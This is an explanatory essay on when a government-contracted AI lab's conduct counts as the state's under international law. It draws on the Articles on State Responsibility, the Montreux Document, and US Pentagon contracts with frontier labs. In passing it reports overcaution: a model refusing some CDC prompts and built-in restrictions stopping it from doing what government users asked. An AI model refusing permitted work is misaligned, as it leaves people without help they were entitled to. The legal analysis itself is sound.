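# Private military contractors as a precedent for when a government-contracted AI lab's conduct counts as the state's

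## State responsibility, military contractors and AI labs: the basic ideas

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state must answer for breaking its obligations and what it then owes to those it has wronged. A state can act only through people, so the law must specify whose conduct counts as the state's own, a step lawyers call attribution. Attribution is easy for a soldier or a customs officer but harder for a company working under a government contract. Governments had to face this difficulty after they began hiring private military and security companies (PMSCs) on a large scale in the 1990s. In 2008, 17 states recorded their understanding of the law in the Montreux Document, a non-binding statement about such companies in armed conflict.

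Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now work for governments too. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics to warfighting. None of the four is part of the US government, so whether their work under these agreements could count as the conduct of the United States depends on rules that lawyers wrote to cover groups such as railway police, prison guards and rebel fighters.

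### Attribution and breach

Those rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), usually known as the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify international law. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is both attributable to it and a breach of its international obligations. For example, a soldier directing traffic performs an act of the state, but that act breaches no obligation. A company may do great harm abroad without any state being responsible for what it did, because the company's conduct isn't attributable to a state.

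By default, private conduct is not attributable to the state. The International Law Commission concedes that the law could, in theory, attribute to a state everything its citizens and companies do. The law avoids this to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organization, and to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account. In 1923, assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the Greek-Albanian border. Jurists consulted by the League of Nations advised that a state answers for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it, or to catch and try the criminals. Even then, the state is responsible for its own negligence and the murder is still attributed only to the murderers.

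Three of the Articles do most of the work where contractors are concerned.

Article 4 says, "The conduct of any State organ shall be considered an act of that State". This means that anything the state's officials and soldiers do in their official capacity, from ministers to army privates, counts as the state's own act.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that are "empowered by the law of that State to exercise elements of the governmental authority". Under this article, a company's conduct counts as the state's only while the company is using public power that the law has given it.

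Article 8 covers private persons who are "in fact acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the state told it to carry out that specific act, or ran the operation in which the company did so.

Articles 5 and 8 differ in what an injured state would have to prove. For Article 5, the International Law Commission gives the example of a private security firm whose guards hold powers of detention and discipline in a prison. The injured state must show that the law granted these public powers and that the guards were using them. It doesn't have to show that the government controlled the guards, who may have had wide discretion. Similarly, if a railway company has its own police, only their policing counts as an act of the state, not the company's ticket sales. Article 8 requires a factual link between the state and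 the conduct complained of, whether or not the law granted any public power. It is enough that the state instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, but a general relationship of dependence on the state is not enough.

Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ or a body with delegated authority is attributable to the state even when the organ or body exceeds its powers or ignores its orders. Article 7 does not extend to private persons who merely act on the state's instructions. Other Articles cover rarer cases, such as a state acknowledging private conduct and adopting it as its own afterwards.

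The Articles, which the UN General Assembly took note of in December 2001, are not a treaty and bind nobody by themselves. They carry weight because international courts, tribunals and other bodies use them, and these had cited the Articles and commentary 154 times by 2012, according to Maddocks (2019) in *Outsourcing of Governmental Functions in Contemporary Conflict*. She also quotes an investment tribunal that in 2005 called them "widely regarded as a codification of customary international law", meaning the law that binds states because they follow it in practice and accept it as law. A government that wanted to deny responsibility for a contractor would therefore do better to argue about how an Article applies than about whether it is law. Article 5 leaves plenty of room for such arguments. Maddocks, a British Army officer who has taught at the US Naval War College, regards its practical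 reach as still unclear, since lawyers disagree about which activities are governmental and what sort of delegation suffices.

### What military contractors do

*The Montreux Document* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2009) defines a private military and security company (PMSC) as any private business that provides military or security services, whatever it calls itself. It lists armed guarding, prisoner detention, the training of local forces and the "maintenance and operation of weapons systems" among those services. It also sets out four situations in which a contractor's violations count as the hiring state's own.

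Maddocks sorts the services into four groups. The first is base support, such as the catering, waste management and recreation that contractors provided for troops in the Balkans. The second is equipment and logistics, which includes servicing weapons systems and vehicles and controlling ammunition. In 2017, about a third of the civilians contracted to support US operations in Iraq and Afghanistan worked in logistics and maintenance. The third is security, which means protecting people, convoys and buildings. In dangerous places, only soldiers used to do this work. The fourth is operational roles. The clearest example is combat, which the companies Executive Outcomes and Sandline International provided to the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone in the 1990s. PMSCs no longer openly offer combat services, but the United States has used contractors to interrogate prisoners, operate military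 equipment and analyse intelligence.

States turned to these companies because armies shrank after the Cold War, deployments to Bosnia, Iraq and Afghanistan dragged on for years, and soldiers lacked the skills to run some of the sophisticated equipment their governments had bought. According to figures that Maddocks cites, there was one contractor for every 60 deployed military personnel in the Gulf War of 1991, one for every ten in Bosnia, one for every two in Kosovo, and three for every two soldiers in Iraq by 2006. Of the three reasons, the shortage of skills carries over most directly to AI. Under the 2025 agreements, the labs were to supply their best language models and also advise the Pentagon on its own strategy for frontier AI, which suggests that the Pentagon lacked some of that expertise in-house.

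A frontier lab could arguably count as a PMSC. Privacy International (2026), which campaigns against surveillance, told a UN working group on PMSCs that the term covers private companies that provide surveillance services for military or security purposes. That is an advocate's reading, and the Montreux list does not mention software or data. But the list is open-ended, and running a model inside a targeting system is close to the maintenance and operation of weapons, which the list includes. For attribution, what a lab does for the state matters much more than whether it is called a PMSC. Article 5 applies to any "person or entity" with delegated authority, and the International Law Commission makes clear that Article 8 can apply to a corporation, so a lab does not have to resemble Executive Outcomes to fall under either.

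### The state's use of a model and the lab's own conduct

The law treats what armed forces do with an AI model very differently from what the company that made the model does, but people debating military AI tend to confuse the two. The war in Iran is a good example of the difference.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude only hours earlier. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders could use the two together to list targets by type,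 such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The White House says US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

Much of what is public about Claude's part comes from unnamed sources. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026) carries a Washington Post account that relies on people familiar with the system. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, spoke more generally of "a variety of advanced AI tools". The uncertainty about Claude's part does not affect attribution, because the officers who chose and approved targets belong to the armed forces, which are an organ of the state. Under Article 4, their conduct is the conduct of the United States whatever software they used. Zigane, in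 *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, reaches the same conclusion for AI-aided hostilities by any state's army.

The worst incident of the war's first day is no exception. A strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Klare puts the total at more than 170. A preliminary assessment by Central Command blamed intelligence maps that did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. Later press accounts mention ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and by late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings. These disagreements bear on whether the United States breached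 the laws of war, which is the other half of Article 2, but not on whose act the strike was. If US forces fired the missile, as US officials have told several news outlets, the strike was an act of the United States, whether the fault lay in an old map, a model's output or an officer who did not check. When Iran's ambassador complained to the Security Council in November about the "weaponization of AI", he named the United States and Israel as the culprits, and these were legally the right parties to complain against.

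So soldiers' use of a licensed model raises no new problem of attribution. The open question is when the lab's own conduct counts as the state's. The lab trains the model, adapts it to military work, maintains and updates it, protects it from theft, and sometimes operates it for the customer. In his March statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), distinguished that work from the fighting, writing that operational decisions belong to the military and that no private company should have a part in them. In June he said that he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). But the March statement also promised the military "continuing support from our engineers" while combat went on. Article 4 does not cover those engineers, who are not soldiers,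 unless the state has made them part of its own organization.

How much a lab still does after it delivers a model is disputed. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In the resulting litigation, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked the parties whether Anthropic can affect how its models function before or after it delivers them or their updates. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company argued that after deployment it has no visibility into the models and cannot shut them down. It had an interest in giving that answer, because the Pentagon was accusing it of interfering in sensitive operations. The court denied Anthropic's petitions on 25 September, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.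 United States Department of War* records. If the company's description is nevertheless accurate, a lab in its position acts mostly before any strike, when it trains, adapts and updates the model. A lab that runs a model on its own servers during an operation would be much more closely involved.

When a procurement official signs an agreement with a lab, the signing is an act of the state, because the International Law Commission treats even an organ's commercial dealings as the state's conduct. But the contract alone does not make what the lab does to perform it the state's conduct. That work must itself fall within Article 5, Article 8 or one of the rarer grounds for attribution.

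### Why attribution matters for an agreement on AI

International agreements on AI would bind states, but companies do most of the development. Suppose two governments promise each other not to train models above a certain size, and a lab in one country then trains such a model under a defense contract. When the other government protests, the lab's government replies that a private company trained the model. Unless the agreement also obliges each government to restrain its companies, whether the lab's government broke its promise depends on whether the lab's conduct is attributable to the state.

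If that reply always succeeded, a state could have a contractor do forbidden work without formally breaking its promise. James Crawford, who led the last years of work on the Articles, reported in 1998 (in a passage quoted by Maddocks) that governments chiefly wanted rules broad enough to stop a state from escaping responsibility through formal definitions of its organs. They also did not want privatization to narrow those rules. But if the reply never succeeded, a government would be responsible for every decision of a company it does not run, including work for purely commercial customers, and few governments would agree to those terms.

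The International Law Commission explains that the Articles are exhaustive only in the absence of a "specific undertaking or guarantee". States that are parties to an AI agreement may therefore write their own rule about whose conduct counts as theirs. If they don't, the general law applies, and a lab's conduct is treated as its own unless someone shows that it counts as the state's.

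## What the Montreux Document says about a state's contractors

### How the document came about

In early 2006, Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, invited governments to work out what existing law required of them when they dealt with private military and security companies (PMSCs). Government experts met over the next two and a half years, and their 17 states adopted the Montreux Document by consensus in Montreux, Switzerland, on 17 September 2008. The ICRC edition lists the United States and the United Kingdom among them, along with Iraq, Afghanistan, Angola and Sierra Leone, where such companies had worked. China also took part, but Russia did not.

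The participants wanted different things from the talks. According to Boggero's *The Swiss Initiative* (2018), abuses by contractors drew American policymakers to the process from the start, and they used it to inform US regulation. Switzerland, as a neutral country, worried that companies would use it as a base for taking part in other people's wars. The ICRC wanted to dispel the belief that contractors worked in a legal vacuum, without judging whether states should hire them. That restraint suited the industry. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Swiss Initiative comes alive* records that two trade associations, one international and one British, quickly backed the text, which treated their members as an established part of international life.

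Human rights groups had hoped for more. Amnesty International (2008), which the organizers occasionally consulted, called the legal part "solid as far as it goes" but complained that the text never mentions due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm by private actors. Boggero thinks states' interests shaped the final document. Cockayne (2008), who informally advised the organizers from mid-2006, discussed both the document's weaknesses and its promise as a basis for better regulation in *Regulating Private Military and Security Companies*. Governments that hire contractors helped write the entire document, so they presumably conceded no more on attribution than they thought the law already required.

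The states that negotiated the Montreux Document had a reason to avoid a treaty. Negotiations on the UN convention against mercenaries began in the late 1970s, and it entered into force only in 2001. It has 37 parties and almost no enforcement, according to *Private Actors, State Responsibility*, a 2024 Stimson Center case study by Anne-Marie Buzatu and James Siebens. Its definition also misses most contractors. *The Privatization of the Use of Force* (Moya, 2015) explains that a mercenary has to meet several conditions at once, including direct participation in combat and pay well above a soldier's. Nationals of a party to the conflict do not qualify, so an American guard whom the US government hired for its war in Iraq would be excluded by nationality alone. The Montreux Document avoids this problem by defining companies by the services they sell.

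Support for the document has grown slowly. *Commentary on Part I of the Montreux Document* (Tougas, 2015) counts 51 states and three international organizations as supporters by November 2014. Switzerland's foreign ministry now counts 61 states, a little under a third of the UN's members, and still three organizations. The supporters set up a forum in 2014 to help one another implement the document, but the Stimson Center study reports no in-person meetings after 2021. A separate UN working group has had the task of drafting an international framework on PMSCs since 2017. In April 2025 it was discussing a revised fourth draft, according to the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA, 2025), which oversees the security industry's own code.

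### What a hiring state accepts

The Montreux Document contains 27 statements of existing law and 73 good practices. It sorts states by their relation to the company, and the first eight statements concern the contracting state, the state that hires the company. This category also includes, "as appropriate", a state whose contractor subcontracts to another private military and security company. The subcontracting provision matters for an AI lab whose model reaches the armed forces inside another company's product, as Claude did inside Palantir's Maven Smart System.

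Under Statement 1, a state keeps its international obligations when it hires a company to carry out some of the work. For example, an occupying power has to restore and ensure public order as far as it can, and it still has that duty if it pays guards to patrol a city and they don't show up. The same logic would apply to an AI agreement. If a state promised that its military models would stay secure, then paid a lab to store them and thieves got in, the state would have broken its promise whether or not the lab's carelessness was attributable to it.

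Statement 2 forbids a state to contract out tasks that the laws of war explicitly assign to a state agent or authority. The document's example is command of a prisoner-of-war camp, which the Third Geneva Convention reserves for a commissioned officer. A state that contracts out such a task breaks the law by making the contract, whatever the company does afterwards. Few tasks fall into this group, so Statement 2 applies to little of the work that labs do now. A government could not put a lab's system in charge of a camp without a responsible officer, but the laws of war do not reserve intelligence analysis or model training for officials.

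Statement 7 deals with attribution. It begins with a concession to governments: entering into a contract does not in itself make the state responsible. The state is responsible, however, for violations by the company or its personnel that are attributable to it under customary international law, and the statement lists four routes:

- The state has incorporated the contractors into its regular armed forces under its own legislation.
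- They belong to organized armed forces, groups or units under a command responsible to the state.
- They have the power to exercise elements of governmental authority and are acting in that capacity.
- They are in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

The first two routes cover people who have effectively become part of the armed forces, whether or not domestic law calls them soldiers. An engineer who maintains a model from the lab's own office is not in that position. The third and fourth routes, which correspond to Articles 5 and 8, are therefore the ones that matter for most of a lab's work. The words "in particular" before the list leave room for the rarer grounds in the Articles.

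Statement 7 covers breaches of the laws of war, human rights law and "other rules of international law", a phrase broad enough to include a future treaty on AI. The document concerns armed conflict, and a lab may train a military model years before it is used in one. But the preface says the same obligations may be instructive in comparable situations, and the law of attribution is the same in peace and war.

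Statement 7 lists when a company's violations are attributable to the contracting state. The document has no equivalent for the company's home state or the state where it operates, but gives them duties to prevent and punish violations. The Stimson Center study is therefore too loose in describing those states as also responsible for the company's actions. The difference would matter if a lab worked for a foreign government, but not when an American lab works for the Pentagon, since the United States is then both contracting state and home state.

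Under Statement 8, the contracting state owes reparation for violations of the laws of war and human rights law when the contractor's wrongful conduct is attributable to the state. The victims' claim against the state therefore doesn't depend on whether the company can pay. Statement 8 leaves out the "other rules" of Statement 7, but this has little practical effect because Article 31 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires full reparation for injury from any internationally wrongful act, which would include a breach of an AI treaty.

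### Whether the wording is narrower than the Articles

The third and fourth routes repeat the central terms of Articles 5 and 8 almost exactly, but the drafters followed each term with a bracketed explanation that uses different words.

| Point | Articles on State Responsibility | Explanation in the Montreux Document |
|---|---|---|
| How the company gets public power | "empowered by the law of that State" | "formally authorized by law or regulation" |
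| What it has power to do | "elements of the governmental authority" | "functions normally conducted by organs of the State" |
| Instructions | "in fact acting on the instructions of" the state in carrying out the conduct | the state "has specifically instructed the private actor's conduct" |
| Direction or control | "under the direction or control of" the state | "actual exercise of effective control" by the state |

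The first difference could decide a case about a lab. Moya points out that Article 5 leaves open whether a state must grant public power through legislation or can do so through an executive act such as a contract. The bracketed words in the Montreux Document mention law and regulation but not contracts. Suppose a defense contract alone gave a lab the power to decide which travellers border guards must detain. An injured state could argue that the contract satisfies Article 5 because the hiring state's law allowed officials to sign it. That argument is harder under the Montreux wording, because the statute behind the contract would itself have to authorize the lab to do the hiring state's work.

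Still, the demand for formality has a basis in the Articles. The International Law Commission's commentary describes Article 5 as a narrow category and requires the state's law to authorize the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority. Moya, too, treats those who fall under Article 5 as the state's agents in law, because the state has delegated a public function to them. On this view, "formally authorized" states explicitly what Article 5 already implied, although it is still unclear how contracts fit.

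On the second point the Montreux wording is, if anything, wider. Soldiers normally cook meals and repair trucks, and neither job involves public power over anyone. Read literally, the words in brackets would make an army caterer's conduct the state's if a regulation authorized the catering. The drafters are unlikely to have meant that. In 1998 James Crawford had explained the draft of Article 5 in very similar language, referring to functions related to those that state bodies normally exercise. The Montreux phrase was probably borrowed as shorthand for governmental authority, and it did not clarify what counts as governmental.

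"Specifically instructed" also looks stricter than Article 8, and the added word matters most when a contractor carries out a fairly specific order in a way the state did not ask for. If the Pentagon told a lab to adapt a model for tracking named individuals, and the lab chose to train it on stolen medical records, a government could cite "specifically" to argue that it had ordered the tracking but not the use of stolen records. A general order to build a useful product would not be enough under either text, because Article 8 already connects the state's instructions to the conduct complained of.

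The last and most substantial difference is that Article 8 lists direction and control as alternatives, while the Montreux explanation covers both with a single test of effective control. International courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. The Montreux Document uses the stricter standard, as does the International Court of Justice, and requires that the state actually exercise the control. An unused contract clause entitling the Pentagon to order changes to a model would therefore not make the lab's conduct attributable to the state.

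Commentators have generally read the document as a restatement of existing law. Tougas says each statement reaffirms a general rule and clarifies how it applies to PMSCs. Moya writes that the text only reiterates existing obligations, and *Some Comments and Observations on the Montreux Document* (2010) likewise describes it as identifying and reasserting the law. Amnesty International objected to what the drafters left out, chiefly the duties a state has even when the contractor's conduct isn't attributable to it. Statements 3 and 4 do contain such duties, though they don't use the term "due diligence".

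The preface supports this reading. In it, the participating states declared that nobody should interpret the document as "limiting, prejudicing or enhancing" existing obligations. A government that relied on the brackets to escape a broader reading of Article 5 would be using the document contrary to the preface.

The wording in brackets may still carry some legal weight. According to the Stimson Center study, a state that endorses the document in effect publicly confirms that it understands its Geneva Convention obligations the way the document describes them. If this means that the text fixes the law, it is hard to reconcile with the preface. A weaker version of the claim is sound, because customary law depends partly on what states accept as law, and a written statement by 61 states is evidence of what they accept. The United States helped write a text under which a private contractor's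 conduct can be attributed to a state, so it could hardly argue now that private status alone rules out attribution. But the same evidence favors the hiring government on the uncertain question of whether a contract can confer public power. A tribunal would probably start from the Articles and use the Montreux wording where their meaning is in doubt.

A non-binding text may also change how companies behave. In research published in 2022 and cited in the Stimson Center study, Charlotte Penel and Ulrich Petersohn found that implementing the Montreux Document had contributed to less violence against civilians during and after hostilities. Their finding has no bearing on which state is responsible when a contractor commits a violation.

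### Whether a frontier lab fits the definition

A lab is a private business, so it counts as a PMSC if a contract has it provide military or security services. The document's list of these services includes "maintenance and operation of weapons systems", which fits some AI work well. If a model steers an armed drone, the engineers who repair and update the model are maintaining part of a weapons system. If the lab also runs the model on its own servers during the flight, it comes close to operating one. A system that ranks targets for officers is a less certain case, because the software informs the use of weapons but does not fire them. Planning deliveries of spare parts fits even less well, and logistics is not on the document's list.

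Labs also give advice, but the list describes that service as "advice to or training of local forces and security personnel". This wording suggests instructors training police in Baghdad more than AI specialists advising officials in Washington, although the list is open-ended.

Other descriptions of the industry cover more of what labs do. Moya cites a 2010 UN report on mercenaries that lists intelligence collection and analysis among the usual functions of PMSCs. Claude reportedly did work of that kind in the war in Iran. There is also no settled usage that would exclude the labs. In *Regulating the private security industry* (2012), Percy found that writers vary considerably in when they use terms such as "private security company" and "PMSC", and in what they mean by them.

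Under the most defensible reading of the Montreux Document, a lab becomes a private military and security company (PMSC) when it takes on certain work, such as keeping a weapon's targeting model running. The definition sets no minimum share of military business, so a company that earns nearly all its money from office software might qualify through one such contract. Whether a lab's conduct is attributed to the state does not depend on this label, so the label's main effect would be to give the contracting government a reason to follow the document's good practices for selecting contractors, setting contract terms and monitoring the work.

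### The industry's code of conduct

The Montreux Document is addressed to states, so security companies asked Switzerland for a mechanism that would hold them directly accountable. This led to the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers in November 2010. According to the Stimson Center study, the code has 70 provisions, including rules on detention and the use of force and bans on torture and gender-based violence. Companies must also set up complaints procedures and cooperate with official investigations.

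More than 700 companies signed the code when nobody was checking whether they followed it. In 2013, companies, governments and civil society groups founded ICoCA to check. Each group has four of the twelve board seats, and a decision needs eight votes, including at least two from each group. Member companies pay fees, assess themselves every year and accept monitoring, including in the field. By late 2023, only 142 companies were members. People had filed 33 complaints against members since 2015, and six companies were found to have committed violations. Those totals are low for an industry that works in war zones, but they may reflect how hard it is for victims to complain as much as how well members behave.

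Governments have given the code more force by requiring contractors to join its association, ICoCA. Switzerland requires membership by law for certain security services abroad, and Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States require it by policy for particular services. Seven governments belonged to the association in late 2023. Uruguay, Belize and Panama have since joined, according to ICoCA's *Shaping Private Security Governance in the Americas*.

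Signing the code would change very little at a frontier lab. The code's rules on force and detention are written for guards who carry guns or hold prisoners, and a lab's engineers usually do neither. A lab could follow all of these rules and still train a model for unlawful surveillance or leave its most dangerous model open to theft. The provisions on complaints and investigations would be easier to apply to labs. Buzatu and Siebens recommend a specialized code for companies and other actors in cyberspace, with audits like ICoCA's, instead of extending the existing code to cover them. AI labs would need a similar code, with rules about training, testing and access to models.

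Even a well-drafted code would not change which conduct is attributed to the state. A government that requires its contractors to be members sets general standards for them, but does not instruct any of them to carry out a particular act. A member that breaks the code may lose its government work, but an injured state would still have to rely on one of the routes in Statement 7 to hold the government responsible for the breach.

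## What governments and AI labs have agreed to

Two of the Montreux Document's grounds for treating a company's conduct as the state's matter most for labs. They depend on whether the state gave the company public power, and whether it instructed the company to do something or controlled how the company did it. To apply them, we need to know who decides what when a government hires a lab. The decisions fall into five groups: the task, the model's design, its permitted uses, its day-to-day operation, and its security. Most public information about these decisions comes from a freedom-of-information lawsuit and Anthropic's two court cases against the Pentagon, so the American record is the fullest.

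### The tasks

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded the four labs prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each. Prototype agreements are US defense contracts made outside ordinary procurement rules to develop and test new technology. The office said these were for developing "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). Agentic software carries out a chain of steps with little supervision. The office called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it would start with products the labs already had and adapt them to military work.

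The Intercept sued for the contract papers and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The legible parts describe the labs' tasks broadly. Their prototypes were to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" anywhere in the armed forces. The labs and the Pentagon would also repeatedly refine the models for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. More specific orders may exist, because later versions of the contracts added items to the Pentagon's purchase list, and the government blacked out their descriptions.

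Under all four agreements, the Pentagon may give the labs test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the labs brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Google also agreed to inform the Pentagon about the AI "tactics and techniques of adversaries".

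The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the labs' forecasts so far contain little evidence. The Pentagon signs the orders, but if it learns about the next generation of models mainly from the companies that make them, those companies will influence which tasks it orders.

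Some of the work has since become routine. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models for its more than three million staff and contractors, with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The portal handles sensitive but unclassified data, and the military version of ChatGPT is meant for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The models support intelligence and combat operations on separate, classified systems.

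### The design of the model

The models a lab supplies to the Pentagon may differ from its public ones. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the best public account of the differences. Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions more reliably. The public Claude also has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the equivalent safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

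In 2025, Anthropic's public model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit was more critical of refusals in general, noting that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

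The Pentagon has its clearest say over design when it tests a model. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test each replacement before it goes into use. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The Pentagon can therefore reject a model or ask for changes, but Anthropic decides how to make them.

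The Pentagon tried to put a requirement about the model's behavior into its contract with OpenAI. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that version P00003 of the prototype agreement called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted that version the same day.

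Both parties deny that OpenAI agreed to the wording. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told Biddle that the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final agreement leaves it out. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this version was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. A Pentagon official blamed the confusion on "stray voltage or wires crossing".

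The signed paper and the lawyer's first answer make it plausible that the clause was in force for a time, but they don't prove it, because an agency may well have released the wrong file under the same version number. Neither side disputes that the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. If OpenAI's account is right, the episode shows that a lab could turn down a design requirement and still get the contract.

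### Permitted uses

Labs have usually set terms that forbid certain uses of their models. Anthropic's terms were looser for the Pentagon than for the public. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon accepted this for a time.

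In the fall of 2025, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every limit and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in an AI strategy memorandum, which ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every department contract for AI services. Lawfare traces the escalation of the dispute to that memorandum. Under such a term, a lab gives up any say over lawful uses, and in practice the government's own lawyers are the first to judge which uses are lawful.

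Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the two it had always had, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company believed that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei presented the limits as a judgment about how the models behave and wrote that he was not second-guessing the military's operational expertise.

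Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, disagreed and accused Anthropic of wanting a role in approving operational decisions. He cited a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no sign that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond the usage limits. But if Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic would have decided whether to allow a particular use, only in cases where the Pentagon wanted to do something the contract forbade.

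Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. The act lets the government make companies supply what it needs for national defense. Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump issued his order against using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred the military's contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government did not invoke the Defense Production Act.

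That same day, OpenAI made a deal to put its models on classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The next day the company published some of the terms in a post titled *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Evans has since summarized the limits as no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

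The contract language that OpenAI published differs from Anthropic's limits, although the two sound similar. It allows the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes, and rules out having it independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have applied even where the government's own rules allowed them. OpenAI also relied on how it would deliver the model. It wrote that the system would run only in the cloud, that OpenAI would keep operating its own safety software, and that employees with security clearances would stay involved.

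Outsiders cannot check much of this. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section in The Intercept's copy of the amended agreement, dated 27 February. The amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the armed forces. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that such close cooperation casts doubt on the limits the labs say they have placed on the Pentagon.

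Google and xAI also reached follow-up agreements for classified networks. The papers released so far for those two companies contain no oversight section, but their classified-network contracts may contain one. The Intercept was still waiting for those contracts when it published its findings in September.

### Anthropic's two court cases

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. The statute in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The statute in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will do so, or will otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt or deny its use.

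Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing its views on military AI, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation went beyond what the statute allows. The government's own behavior counted heavily against it. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

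The government's explanation of the risk had also changed. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. A week later he wrote only that a future update might be harmful. The government's lawyers later told the court that real-time access to the model was not the Pentagon's true concern.

According to MeriTalk, the ruling also went against eight other agencies that had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. It did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and Lin said the department was free to choose its own AI supplier. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, expected the government to fight the decision.

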